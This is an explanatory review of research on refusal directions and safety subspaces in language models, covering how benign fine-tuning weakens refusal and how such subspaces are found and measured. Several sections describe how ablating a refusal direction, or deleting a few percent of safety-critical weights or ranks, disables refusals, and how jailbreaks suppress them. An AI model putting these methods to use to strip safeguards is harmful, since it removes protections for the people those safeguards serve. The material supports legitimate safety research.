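# Testing whether weight updates preserve the subspaces that carry safety behavior

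## What is a safety subspace, and why might fine-tuning damage it?

A safety subspace is a small set of directions, in either a language model's activations or its weights, on which the model's safety behavior supposedly depends. Safety behavior here mostly means refusing harmful requests. Companies and individual developers routinely fine-tune finished models on their own data, and this often makes a model refuse less, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. If refusal depends on a few directions, a developer could check whether an update had disturbed them, or constrain the training to prevent this.

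### Weights, activations and where refusal comes from

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of this research uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by large matrices and adds the results to a running total. The numbers in the matrices are the weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The vectors are the activations. The model computes new ones for each prompt, and each belongs to a particular layer and token position.

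Models learn to refuse late in their training. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, and the result will continue a request for a poison about as readily as a request for a cake recipe. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then train it towards the answers that people prefer when they compare several. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as a routing problem, in which the model already represents harmful content internally and post-training only connects those representations to refusals. If that is right, refusal is a small addition to what the model already knows, and it would not be surprising if later training disrupted it.

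### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower dataset, such as medical questions or a company's support tickets. For any weight matrix W, the weight update ΔW is the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before it. In full fine-tuning, every entry of ΔW can be nonzero.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original matrix W₀ frozen and learn the update as a product of two thin matrices:

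W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so ΔW is zero when training begins. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), LoRA trains r × (d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or under 0.8% of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries.

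LoRA was originally meant to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning, and it relied on a guess that the weight changes a new task requires have low rank anyway. For any input vector x, BAx is a linear combination of the columns of B, so a rank-16 update can change the weight matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions out of 4,096. A LoRA update is therefore confined to a small subspace, and one can calculate how far that subspace overlaps with another.

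### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) unexpectedly found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned two models for one pass over Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on 100 openly harmful examples instead raised the shares to 91.8% and 80.0%.

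Both models are now long out of date, but newer models show the same effect. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, using one pass of LoRA on benign data from up to five subject areas. Average refusal across seven benchmarks fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. It fell by 0 to 5.6 percentage points after training on mathematics and by 26 to 44 points after training on general instructions. Programming data lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B. These are single runs, so the small differences mean little, but a drop from 78% to 14% is too large to be noise.

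The usual yardstick in this literature is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully:

ASR = (harmful requests answered harmfully) / (all harmful requests tried)

A judge, nearly always another language model, decides what counts as harmful. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The training was rough, with five passes over the data, and it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The training method evidently matters as much as the data. With LoRA, the same 100 examples lowered the ASR to 2.4%, though 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

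A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so one also needs the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones ("how do I kill a Python process?") that a model turns down. Test sets therefore pair harmful prompts with benign ones. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses 420 harmful and 350 benign prompts. Measuring over-refusal can change the diagnosis. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited fine-tuned models that other people had published. Compliance with harmful requests had increased on average among the derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B but not among those of Qwen3-1.7B, where the main damage was extra refusal of harmless prompts.

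That audit is one of several reasons to doubt that fine-tuning always reduces safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give another in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four small models with LoRA for five epochs (passes over the data) on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training. Some of the apparent damage was also a judging error, because models trained on multiple-choice questions began answering harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters unsafe.

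Studies don't always agree, even on the same model and similar data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA on grade-school mathematics, whereas Seth and colleagues measured a fall of 2.8 points. Differences in setup may fully explain the disagreement, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup shift safety scores considerably. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the headline numbers suggest: benign fine-tuning often weakens refusal, sometimes drastically, but nobody can yet tell from the dataset alone how much.

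### Directions, subspaces and projection

To see what it would mean for refusal to depend on a direction, shrink the activations from 4,096 numbers to two. Suppose the direction that matters is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a harmful prompt produces the activation h = (2, 1). The amount of h that lies along u is their dot product: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Projection splits h into two parts:

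- the part along u, which is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)
- the remainder, which is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The remainder is orthogonal to u, meaning at right angles to it: their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the amount along u is above 1.5. If fine-tuning shifts h by (0.8, −0.6) to (2.8, 0.4), the amount along u is still 2, and the model still refuses. A shift of the same length by (−0.6, −0.8) takes h to (1.4, 0.2), where the amount along u is 1, and the model complies. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusal without moving h, by changing the later layers so that they respond to (0, 1) instead of u, a rotation of about 37 degrees. The amount of the original h along (0, 1) is only 1, so the model complies.

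A subspace extends this from one direction to several and contains every weighted sum of them. If the columns of a matrix U are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the subspace, then P = UUᵀ is the matrix that projects onto it. Px is the part of a vector x inside the subspace, and x − Px is the part outside. For a weight update ΔW, PΔW is the part that writes into the subspace, and ΔW − PΔW is the rest. The projection defenses in this field all keep one part and discard or shrink the other, but they differ in which part they keep.

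### Two spaces under one name

Writers use "safety subspace" to mean either a subspace of a model's activation space or a subspace of its weight space. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction in activation space is a list of 4,096 numbers. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A direction in weight space is a way of changing the weights, so for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it is a list of nearly 17 million numbers.

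SafeLoRA and SaLoRA are different defenses despite their similar names. As Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe them, SafeLoRA takes its subspace from the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training, while SaLoRA tries to preserve the activations that safety prompts produce.

Weight space and activation space are connected, because a weight update changes a layer's output on an input x by ΔWx. But the size of an update doesn't determine how much it changes the activations. A very large update leaves a harmful prompt's activations unchanged if ΔWx is zero for the inputs that prompt produces, while a small update that lines up with those inputs can change them a lot. Activations at layer 20 can also shift because training changed the weights of layer 5. So "the update preserved the safety subspace" means little until the reader knows which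 space the subspace is in and how its directions were found. Han and Takahashi deliberately go from one space to the other by extracting a direction from activations and turning it into a rank-1 weight update, which a user can attach to a fine-tuned model to strengthen its refusals.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The subspace hypothesis is really three claims, and evidence for one of them is often presented as if it supported them all.

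1. Safety behavior depends on a few directions.
2. Fine-tuning damages safety by moving activations or weights along those directions, or by rotating the directions themselves.
3. Keeping the directions fixed keeps the behavior.

If deleting a direction abolishes refusal, the model needs that direction to refuse, but fine-tuning might still do its harm somewhere else. Guo and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. In their fine-tuned Llama, the internal signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but a signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up higher. The stronger compliance signal overrode the refusal signal without erasing it.

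The third claim is stronger still, since it requires that training cannot cause harmful answers in any other way. It is also the claim a defense relies on. *RefusalGuard*, for example, bases its method on the idea that preserving the geometry of refusal preserves safety. A good score for one such method does not establish that the idea holds in general.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several rivals to the subspace hypothesis: that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that models revert towards what they learned in pretraining, and that the damage depends on how much the new data resembles the old safety data. Each could explain the loss of refusal without the subspace account, though none rules it out. Seth and colleagues, whose software includes several subspace methods, call the low-rank account contested and treat it as a hypothesis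 for users to test.

### Who could use the tests and defenses

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service is in the strongest position to test whether an update preserves the safety subspace, because it runs the training and has the weights from before and after. The customer supplies only the data. Filtering that data is not enough, because benign examples can weaken refusal without containing anything harmful for a filter to detect.

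OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Some of the business is moving to open models. Tinker, a service from the startup Thinking Machines, fine-tunes open-weight models, some with more than a trillion parameters, using only LoRA, and lets customers download the result. Thinking Machines also released its own first model with its full weights public and fine-tuning already available, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

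A developer who adapts an open model on their own machines can do everything such a company can if they know there is a problem, but Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers probably don't. An organization that downloads somebody else's fine-tuned model has fewer options. It can compare the weights with the original and patch them, but it can't change the training and may never learn what data was used.

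None of this stops someone who wants to remove the refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that their training-time defense, which freezes some of the layers, can protect a customer whose data is accidentally a few percent harmful, but not against someone who deliberately chooses how much harmful data to include. Anyone who has the weights can also train without the defense. For instance, a Tinker customer could download a protected model and train it further at home.

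## How are safety directions and subspaces found?

Researchers look for safety directions in four main ways. They compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, compare its weights before and after safety training, remove parts of the weights to see which ones refusals depend on, or calculate which weight changes would most alter its answers to safety examples.

### The difference of mean activations

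The simplest method needs a few hundred prompts and no training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied it to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations at a given layer and token position over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

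r = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts produce the activations (2, 5) and (4, 3), and two harmless prompts produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The means are (3, 4) and (0, 0), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Arditi and colleagues read the activations at the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, just before the model begins its answer. Each combination of layer and token position yields one candidate direction. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

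Some researchers average over different prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds a direction by contrasting prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. This direction tracks the model's behavior instead of a dataset's labels, which matters when the model answers many harmful requests or refuses many harmless ones.

### Separating prompts versus causing refusals

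A difference of means reflects anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts on average. If the harmful prompts are shorter or mention weapons more often, r will partly encode length or weapons. In the toy example, suppose the first number drives refusal, while the second only records whether a prompt mentions weapons and has no effect on the answer. The second number separates the two sets slightly better than the first, but erasing it from the average harmful activation leaves (3, 0), and the model still refuses.

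Something similar happens in a real model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. More than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers damaged safety less than removing weights chosen by a method described below.

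According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around safety training, suppress the refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

To show that a direction causes refusal, one has to intervene on it. Ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along r̂, and addition pushes the activations towards the harmful average:

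ablation: h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh)

addition: h′ = h + r

Arditi and colleagues tested ablating and adding the direction on prompts they hadn't used to find it. Ablating it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

This is strong evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that refusal depends on that direction alone. When the researchers removed the direction from Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 79.9% without the developer's standard system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and only 22.6% with it. Something else could apparently keep the model refusing. A successful ablation also doesn't identify the exact direction that later layers use. In the toy example, erasing r̂ from (3, 4) leaves (0, 0) and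 stops the refusal, even though the refusal depended only on the first number.

### More than one direction

If several directions can pass the same test, a search might find the others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search by gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains a model's weights. They freeze the weights and adjust only a vector r, using the sum of three penalties:

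L = λ₁L_ablation + λ₂L_addition + λ₃L_retain

The first penalty falls when ablating r makes the model answer harmful prompts, and the second falls when adding r makes it refuse harmless ones. The third rises when ablating r changes the model's answers to harmless prompts. The λs weight the three penalties. The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the mean difference or better, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, they reduced the damage from ablation by 40% on average.

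The same search can look for several directions at once. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones, sets of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where the b's are orthogonal unit directions and the λs are not all zero. The goal is for every direction inside the cone to control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone got worse as dimensions were added. A cone is smaller than the subspace containing it, because a subspace also allows negative weights. A five-dimensional cone of this kind covers only one thirty-second of the directions in its subspace. *RefusalGuard* protects the whole subspace, including directions that the cone leaves out.

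Orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. Ablating one at an early layer changed how strongly later layers expressed another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that could each be ablated without changing how strongly any layer expressed the others, and found several that still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together disabled refusal more effectively than ablating the mean-difference direction. However, the researchers used the mean-difference direction to generate the example answers for their search, so they didn't find the new directions wholly independently of it.

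Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, took a different route to several directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training in refusing jailbreaks and recorded its activations before and after. They then fitted the linear map that best predicts the new activations from the old ones:

h_after ≈ M h_before + b

If training had changed nothing, M would be the identity matrix I, so M − I captures the change. Pan and colleagues broke M − I into orthogonal directions, ranked by the size of the change. The top-ranked direction at each layer predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing the one at layer 25 eliminated all of the fine-tuned model's refusals. Lower-ranked directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as fictional framing or role-play. Removing one of these at layer 14 stopped the model refusing one family of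 jailbreaks but not the others. But the method can only find what the extra training changed. Llama could already refuse plain harmful requests, and features it already had may not appear in M − I.

Models refuse many kinds of requests, not only harmful ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate mean difference for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer and tasks that the model can't perform. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Typical values in Gemma-2-9B were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees, so the directions are clearly different but far from orthogonal.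 Part of the similarity may come from the method, because they subtracted the mean of the same harmless prompts for most categories.

Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As Joad and colleagues increased the strength, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The style of refusal differed between directions, with one producing moral objections and another producing statements that the model isn't human. Removing directions had less uniform effects. On a test set covering all the categories, removing a single category's direction from Gemma reversed at most 14.1% of refusals, whereas removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 reversed 81.1%.

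That may explain why Arditi and colleagues got such strong results from one direction. Their harmful prompts came from four datasets, and averaging over a varied set would tend to cancel what is specific to each type of request and keep what the types share. Joad and colleagues also found shared features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some refusal features recurred across categories, while others appeared in only one or two.

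### Choosing a direction without reading the answers

Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions partly by checking for words that typically begin a refusal. That is fragile, since "I can do that!" begins with the same word as "I can't help with that". Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, make the choice from activations alone. They first pick the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts look least alike. For each candidate, they add the direction on harmless prompts and ablate it on harmful ones, then compute

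score = cos(harmless with r added, harmful) + cos(harmful with r ablated, harmless)

where each term compares mean activations over the chosen layers. A good candidate makes harmless prompts look harmful inside the model and harmful prompts look harmless. Across eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the highest-scoring directions generally controlled refusal about as well as those chosen by matching words.

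Siu and colleagues then told the models to refuse everything, so that the answers contained no useful signal. When they did this only for the prompts used to choose a direction, the results hardly changed. When they also did it for the prompts used to compute the mean differences, the method often failed, because better selection can't make up for poor candidate directions. In Qwen2.5-72B, the attack success rate after ablation was 17% instead of 89%, so the extracted direction no longer controlled refusal well.

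The linear account has limits. Siu and colleagues added a refusal direction at increasing strengths to models with weakened safety training, but the models didn't steadily become safer. At two and three times the original strength, one altered Gemma model complied with more harmful requests than it did without the addition.

### The difference between aligned and base weights

A second approach compares weights and needs no prompts. Developers often publish both the base model, from before post-training, and the aligned model that comes out of it. For each weight matrix, one subtracts the base weights from the aligned ones and applies singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

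W_aligned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the singular value decomposition takes the part of the input along one direction, vᵢ, scales it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along another direction, uᵢ. The pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. The first few u's span the subspace of interest, or the first few v's for a subspace of inputs.

Post-training teaches more than refusal, so the weight difference also includes changes that help the model follow instructions, hold a conversation and format its answers. The leading pieces are the largest changes, whatever their purpose, and a small change may matter more for refusal than a large one. A causal check would subtract the leading pieces from the aligned weights and test whether the model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities. Without such a check, the decomposition only describes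 what post-training changed. SafeLoRA still relies on this weight difference, while *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that safety has a linearly distinct subspace.

Pan and colleagues had a cleaner contrast, because their extra training specifically targeted refusing jailbreaks without refusing harmless prompts. But they decomposed a change in activations, so their directions are not singular vectors of a weight difference.

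### Removing weights and ranks

Wei and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a model that refusals need and other abilities don't. They studied two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. Their first method scores every individual weight:

importance of Wᵢⱼ = average of |Wᵢⱼ × ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

Here L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded answer a low probability. ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ is the rate at which L changes with the weight Wᵢⱼ. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues computed one set of scores on harmful requests with refusals as the answers, and another on ordinary instructions.

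Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores destroyed the 7B model's ability to refuse, but it also cut average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 58% to about 35%. A model needs grammar to write a refusal, so many weights that matter for refusals also matter for other tasks. The researchers therefore selected only the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary instructions. Deleting these, less than 3% of the total, brought the attack success rate close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%, which could still be a noticeable loss from the original 58%.

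Their second method removes ranks, meaning rank-1 pieces of a weight matrix. They pass safety examples through a layer, collect its outputs and find the few directions that carry most of the output. The matrix Πˢ projects onto these directions, and Πᵘ does the same for ordinary instructions. The part of W to remove is

S = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

The edit subtracts S = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW from the weight matrix W. Reading from the right, W produces the layer's output, Πˢ keeps the part along the safety directions, and I − Πᵘ removes whatever also lies along the ordinary ones. Editing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, was enough to disable most refusals. In one case, Wei and colleagues removed the top six safety ranks while sparing the top 96 ordinary ones, and the attack success rate reached 71% while accuracy remained at 58%. Removing only the top safety rank, without sparing any ordinary ones,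 cut accuracy to 38%.

This method includes a causal check, because the researchers delete part of the model and observe that refusals disappear. But freezing the most safety-relevant weights gave little protection when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca. Even with 67% of all weights frozen, the attack success rate reached 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. With only 10 examples, freezing helped more, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. Changes to the unfrozen weights may have bypassed the old mechanism.

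### The Fisher information matrix

The fourth approach measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its weights. Take a prompt x and an answer y. The gradient g is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as that weight increases. The Fisher information matrix multiplies g by its own transpose and averages over prompts and over answers drawn from the model:

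F = average of g gᵀ, where g = ∇ log p(y | x)

For a small weight change δ, the quantity ½ δᵀFδ approximates how far the model's probabilities move on those prompts. Suppose a model has two weights and

F = [100, 0; 0, 1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The same change to the second weight gives 0.005, a hundred times less. In a real model the most sensitive directions usually mix many weights. They are the leading eigenvectors of F, the ones with the largest eigenvalues, and together they span the Fisher safety subspace.

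*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical justification for this subspace. If the starting model is already optimal on the safety examples, the safety it loses through a small update δ is approximately ½ δᵀFδ. For a given step size, moving along the leading eigenvectors of F therefore reduces safety the most. Real models are not optimal, but the researchers say their main results hold under weaker assumptions.

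The full matrix, F, is too large to compute. For one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it would have nearly 17 million rows and as many columns. Springer and colleagues use random projection to compress the gradients from 100 safe answers, and find that a few eigenvalues dominate. Some of this concentration is unavoidable because a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but the steep decline among those 100 is informative.

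Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, compute F only for the LoRA weights, which are far fewer, using 500 examples. They use the answers recorded in the dataset, a common shortcut that gives a biased estimate. On average, about eight eigenvectors per layer accounted for 90% of the total. Random training data gave a nearly flat spectrum, so the concentration isn't just due to using few examples. The 500 examples include both refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts, and the calculation doesn't separate them, so the subspace may cover both.

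A large eigenvalue guarantees that the model's probabilities will change, but not that the model will stop refusing. The change might only replace "I can't help with that" with "I'm unable to assist", so behavior has to be measured separately. Springer and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned models whose updates overlapped more with the sensitive directions generally gave more harmful answers, but the pattern didn't hold for LoRA. Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and found that blocking updates in the subspace raised the final safety score from about 44 to 80 out of 100. Their table of comparisons has no run that blocks a random subspace of the same size, which would have shown how much the choice of directions matters.

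### Do the methods agree?

The four approaches don't even produce the same kind of object. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix in a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, they give:

| Method | What it finds | Numbers needed to describe one |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | a direction in the activations | 4,096 |
| Weight difference | an input direction paired with an output direction | 8,192 |
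| Pruning | a set of individual weights | one position per weight |
| Rank removal | an output direction of the matrix | 4,096 |
| Fisher matrix | a pattern of change across the whole matrix | 16,777,216 |

If a matrix writes directly into the running total of activations, its output directions are in the same space as the refusal direction, so one could simply compute the angles between them. To compare a Fisher eigenvector with the refusal direction, one would first have to convert it into the activation changes it causes on particular prompts.

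Few studies test whether the methods agree. Pan and colleagues come closest, comparing the directions from their activation shift with an ordinary refusal direction. At each layer, they picked the one of the first 100 directions that best predicted whether the model would refuse. Its accuracy was close to the refusal direction's, even though all 100 had near-zero cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Directions taken from the activations themselves, without comparing before and after training, failed the same test, so trying 100 candidates doesn't by itself explain the result. Two methods can therefore find almost unrelated directions that predict the same behavior. Pan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary refusal direction combines several safety features.

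Springer and colleagues prove that if the gradients on safety examples are concentrated in a few activation directions, the Fisher matrix of the weights must also have low rank. This explains why activation-based and weight-based methods might both find small subspaces. It doesn't show that ablating the refusal direction and moving the weights along the leading Fisher eigenvectors would disable the same refusals.

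## How do you measure whether an update preserved a subspace?

After fine-tuning, a researcher can check a safety subspace found in the original model in two ways, which *RefusalGuard* calls anchored and comparative analysis. An anchored analysis keeps the original directions and tracks how the fine-tuned model's activations move relative to them. A comparative analysis extracts directions from the fine-tuned model by the same method and compares them with the originals. The measures are easy to compute, but each misses some kinds of damage, and several mean little unless one knows what value chance or noise alone would produce.

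### Rotation and shrinkage

The most common measure is the cosine similarity between the refusal directions before and after the update. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) treats an absolute value close to 1 as minor drift and one close to 0 as significant drift. Taking the absolute value is slightly risky because a completely reversed direction, with a cosine of −1, would count as unchanged.

Cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose the original refusal direction is (3, 0, 0), and two separate fine-tuning runs change it as follows:

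| | Direction | Cosine with the original | Length | Amount along the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After run A | (2.4, 1.8, 0) | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| After run B | (1.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For run A, the dot product of the old and new directions is 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 and the product of their lengths is 3 × 3 = 9, so the cosine is 0.8. The direction rotated by about 37 degrees and kept its length. In run B, the direction shrank to half its length without rotating, so the cosine is 1 because it doesn't measure changes in length.

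When a refusal direction halves in length, the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts are half as far apart. Whether that matters depends on how widely the activations for individual prompts scatter around those averages. If the scatter also halved, the two kinds of prompt would be as easy to tell apart as before.

Lengths also depend on the scale of the activations, which grows from layer to layer and differs between models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, therefore divide the length of each direction by the average length of the activations at that layer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, follow a single model through several rounds of training, so they can compare each length with the original model's length at the same layer.

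The last column of the table is the new length times the cosine, which gives the distance between the two averages along the old direction. This distance falls when the new direction rotates and also when it shrinks, so a drop alone doesn't show which change occurred. That is a good reason to report the cosine and the length separately.

### Projecting new activations onto the old directions

An anchored analysis needs no new direction. For a single unit direction r̂, one computes r̂ᵀh for the new model's activations on harmful prompts and checks whether it has fallen. For a subspace with k orthogonal unit directions as the columns of B₀, *RefusalGuard* uses

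z = B₀ᵀh

where the length of z measures how strongly the activation h expresses the old subspace. A second measure, the cosine between h and its projection, works out as the length of z divided by the length of h. It corrects for activations that have grown or shrunk overall.

A projection's length doesn't show its sign, so one should also look at the individual coordinates of z. If a harmful prompt's activation moves from (3, 1, 0) to (−3, 1, 0), its projection onto the first axis still has length 3 but points the opposite way, and would probably have the opposite effect on refusal. One should also project the harmless prompts. If fine-tuning moves harmful and harmless activations equally far along the refusal direction, the projection of the harmful ones rises, but the model is no better at telling the two apart and may just refuse more of both.

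*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of measurement into a screening score for open models. The method extracts refusal directions from several layers of a reference model, such as the official Llama release. For each derivative of that model, it averages the cosines between those directions and the derivative's activations on 11 openly harmful prompts and 11 jailbreaks. It then converts the drop relative to the reference into a score from 0 to 100, using other derivatives with measured attack success rates. The score tracked attack success rates well across 18 further models, but the underlying cosines sometimes ranked models wrongly. One Gemma derivative had a lower average cosine on harmful prompts than the official model (−0.026 against 0.037) but answered fewer harmful requests (7.6% against 23.0%).

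Fine-tuning can change how later layers respond to a layer's activations without changing the activations themselves. These measures can't detect that change, and neither can the cosine and length of a direction re-extracted at the same layer.

### Comparing whole subspaces

The same subspace has many bases, so comparing two subspaces direction by direction doesn't work. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane, and (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) span the same plane. Comparing the first direction in each pair, then the second, gives cosines of 0.6, as if the plane had rotated by 53 degrees.

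Principal angles avoid the problem because they don't depend on which basis is chosen for each subspace. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions orthogonal to the pair already chosen, and so on, giving k angles for two k-dimensional subspaces. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) computes them by applying singular value decomposition to V_AᵀV_B, where V_A and V_B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces. The singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. An angle near 0 means that the subspaces nearly share a direction, and an angle near 90 degrees means that one subspace has a direction almost absent from the other. For the two bases of the same plane, both angles are 0.

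Researchers usually condense the angles into one number. *RefusalGuard* subtracts the average cosine from 1:

drift = 1 − (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ)/k

The drift score loses information about the individual angles. If two planes share one direction and are orthogonal in the other, the angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the drift is 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If both angles are 60 degrees, the drift is also 0.5. The first model has kept one direction perfectly and lost the other, while the second has kept half of each, so their refusal behavior could be quite different. When k is small, it's better to report all the angles.

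Even the full list weights every direction in the subspace equally, although one may have most of the effect on safety behavior. It also can't detect changes inside the subspace. For example, activations can leave a refusal cone without leaving the subspace that contains it. *RefusalGuard* therefore also tracks how harmful activations spread over the coordinates of the cone, and whether they bunch up near its edge.

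### How much of a weight update falls inside

The measures so far concern activations or subspaces extracted from them, though principal angles work in any space. For a weight update ΔW, one can ask directly what share of it falls inside a given subspace. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* uses the energy-kept ratio:

share = ‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

The share of an update's energy that lies in the subspace is ‖PΔW‖²/‖ΔW‖², where P projects onto the subspace and the energy ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Suppose ΔW = [3, 0; 0, 4] and the subspace is the first output direction. Then PΔW = [3, 0; 0, 0], and the share is 9/25 = 0.36.

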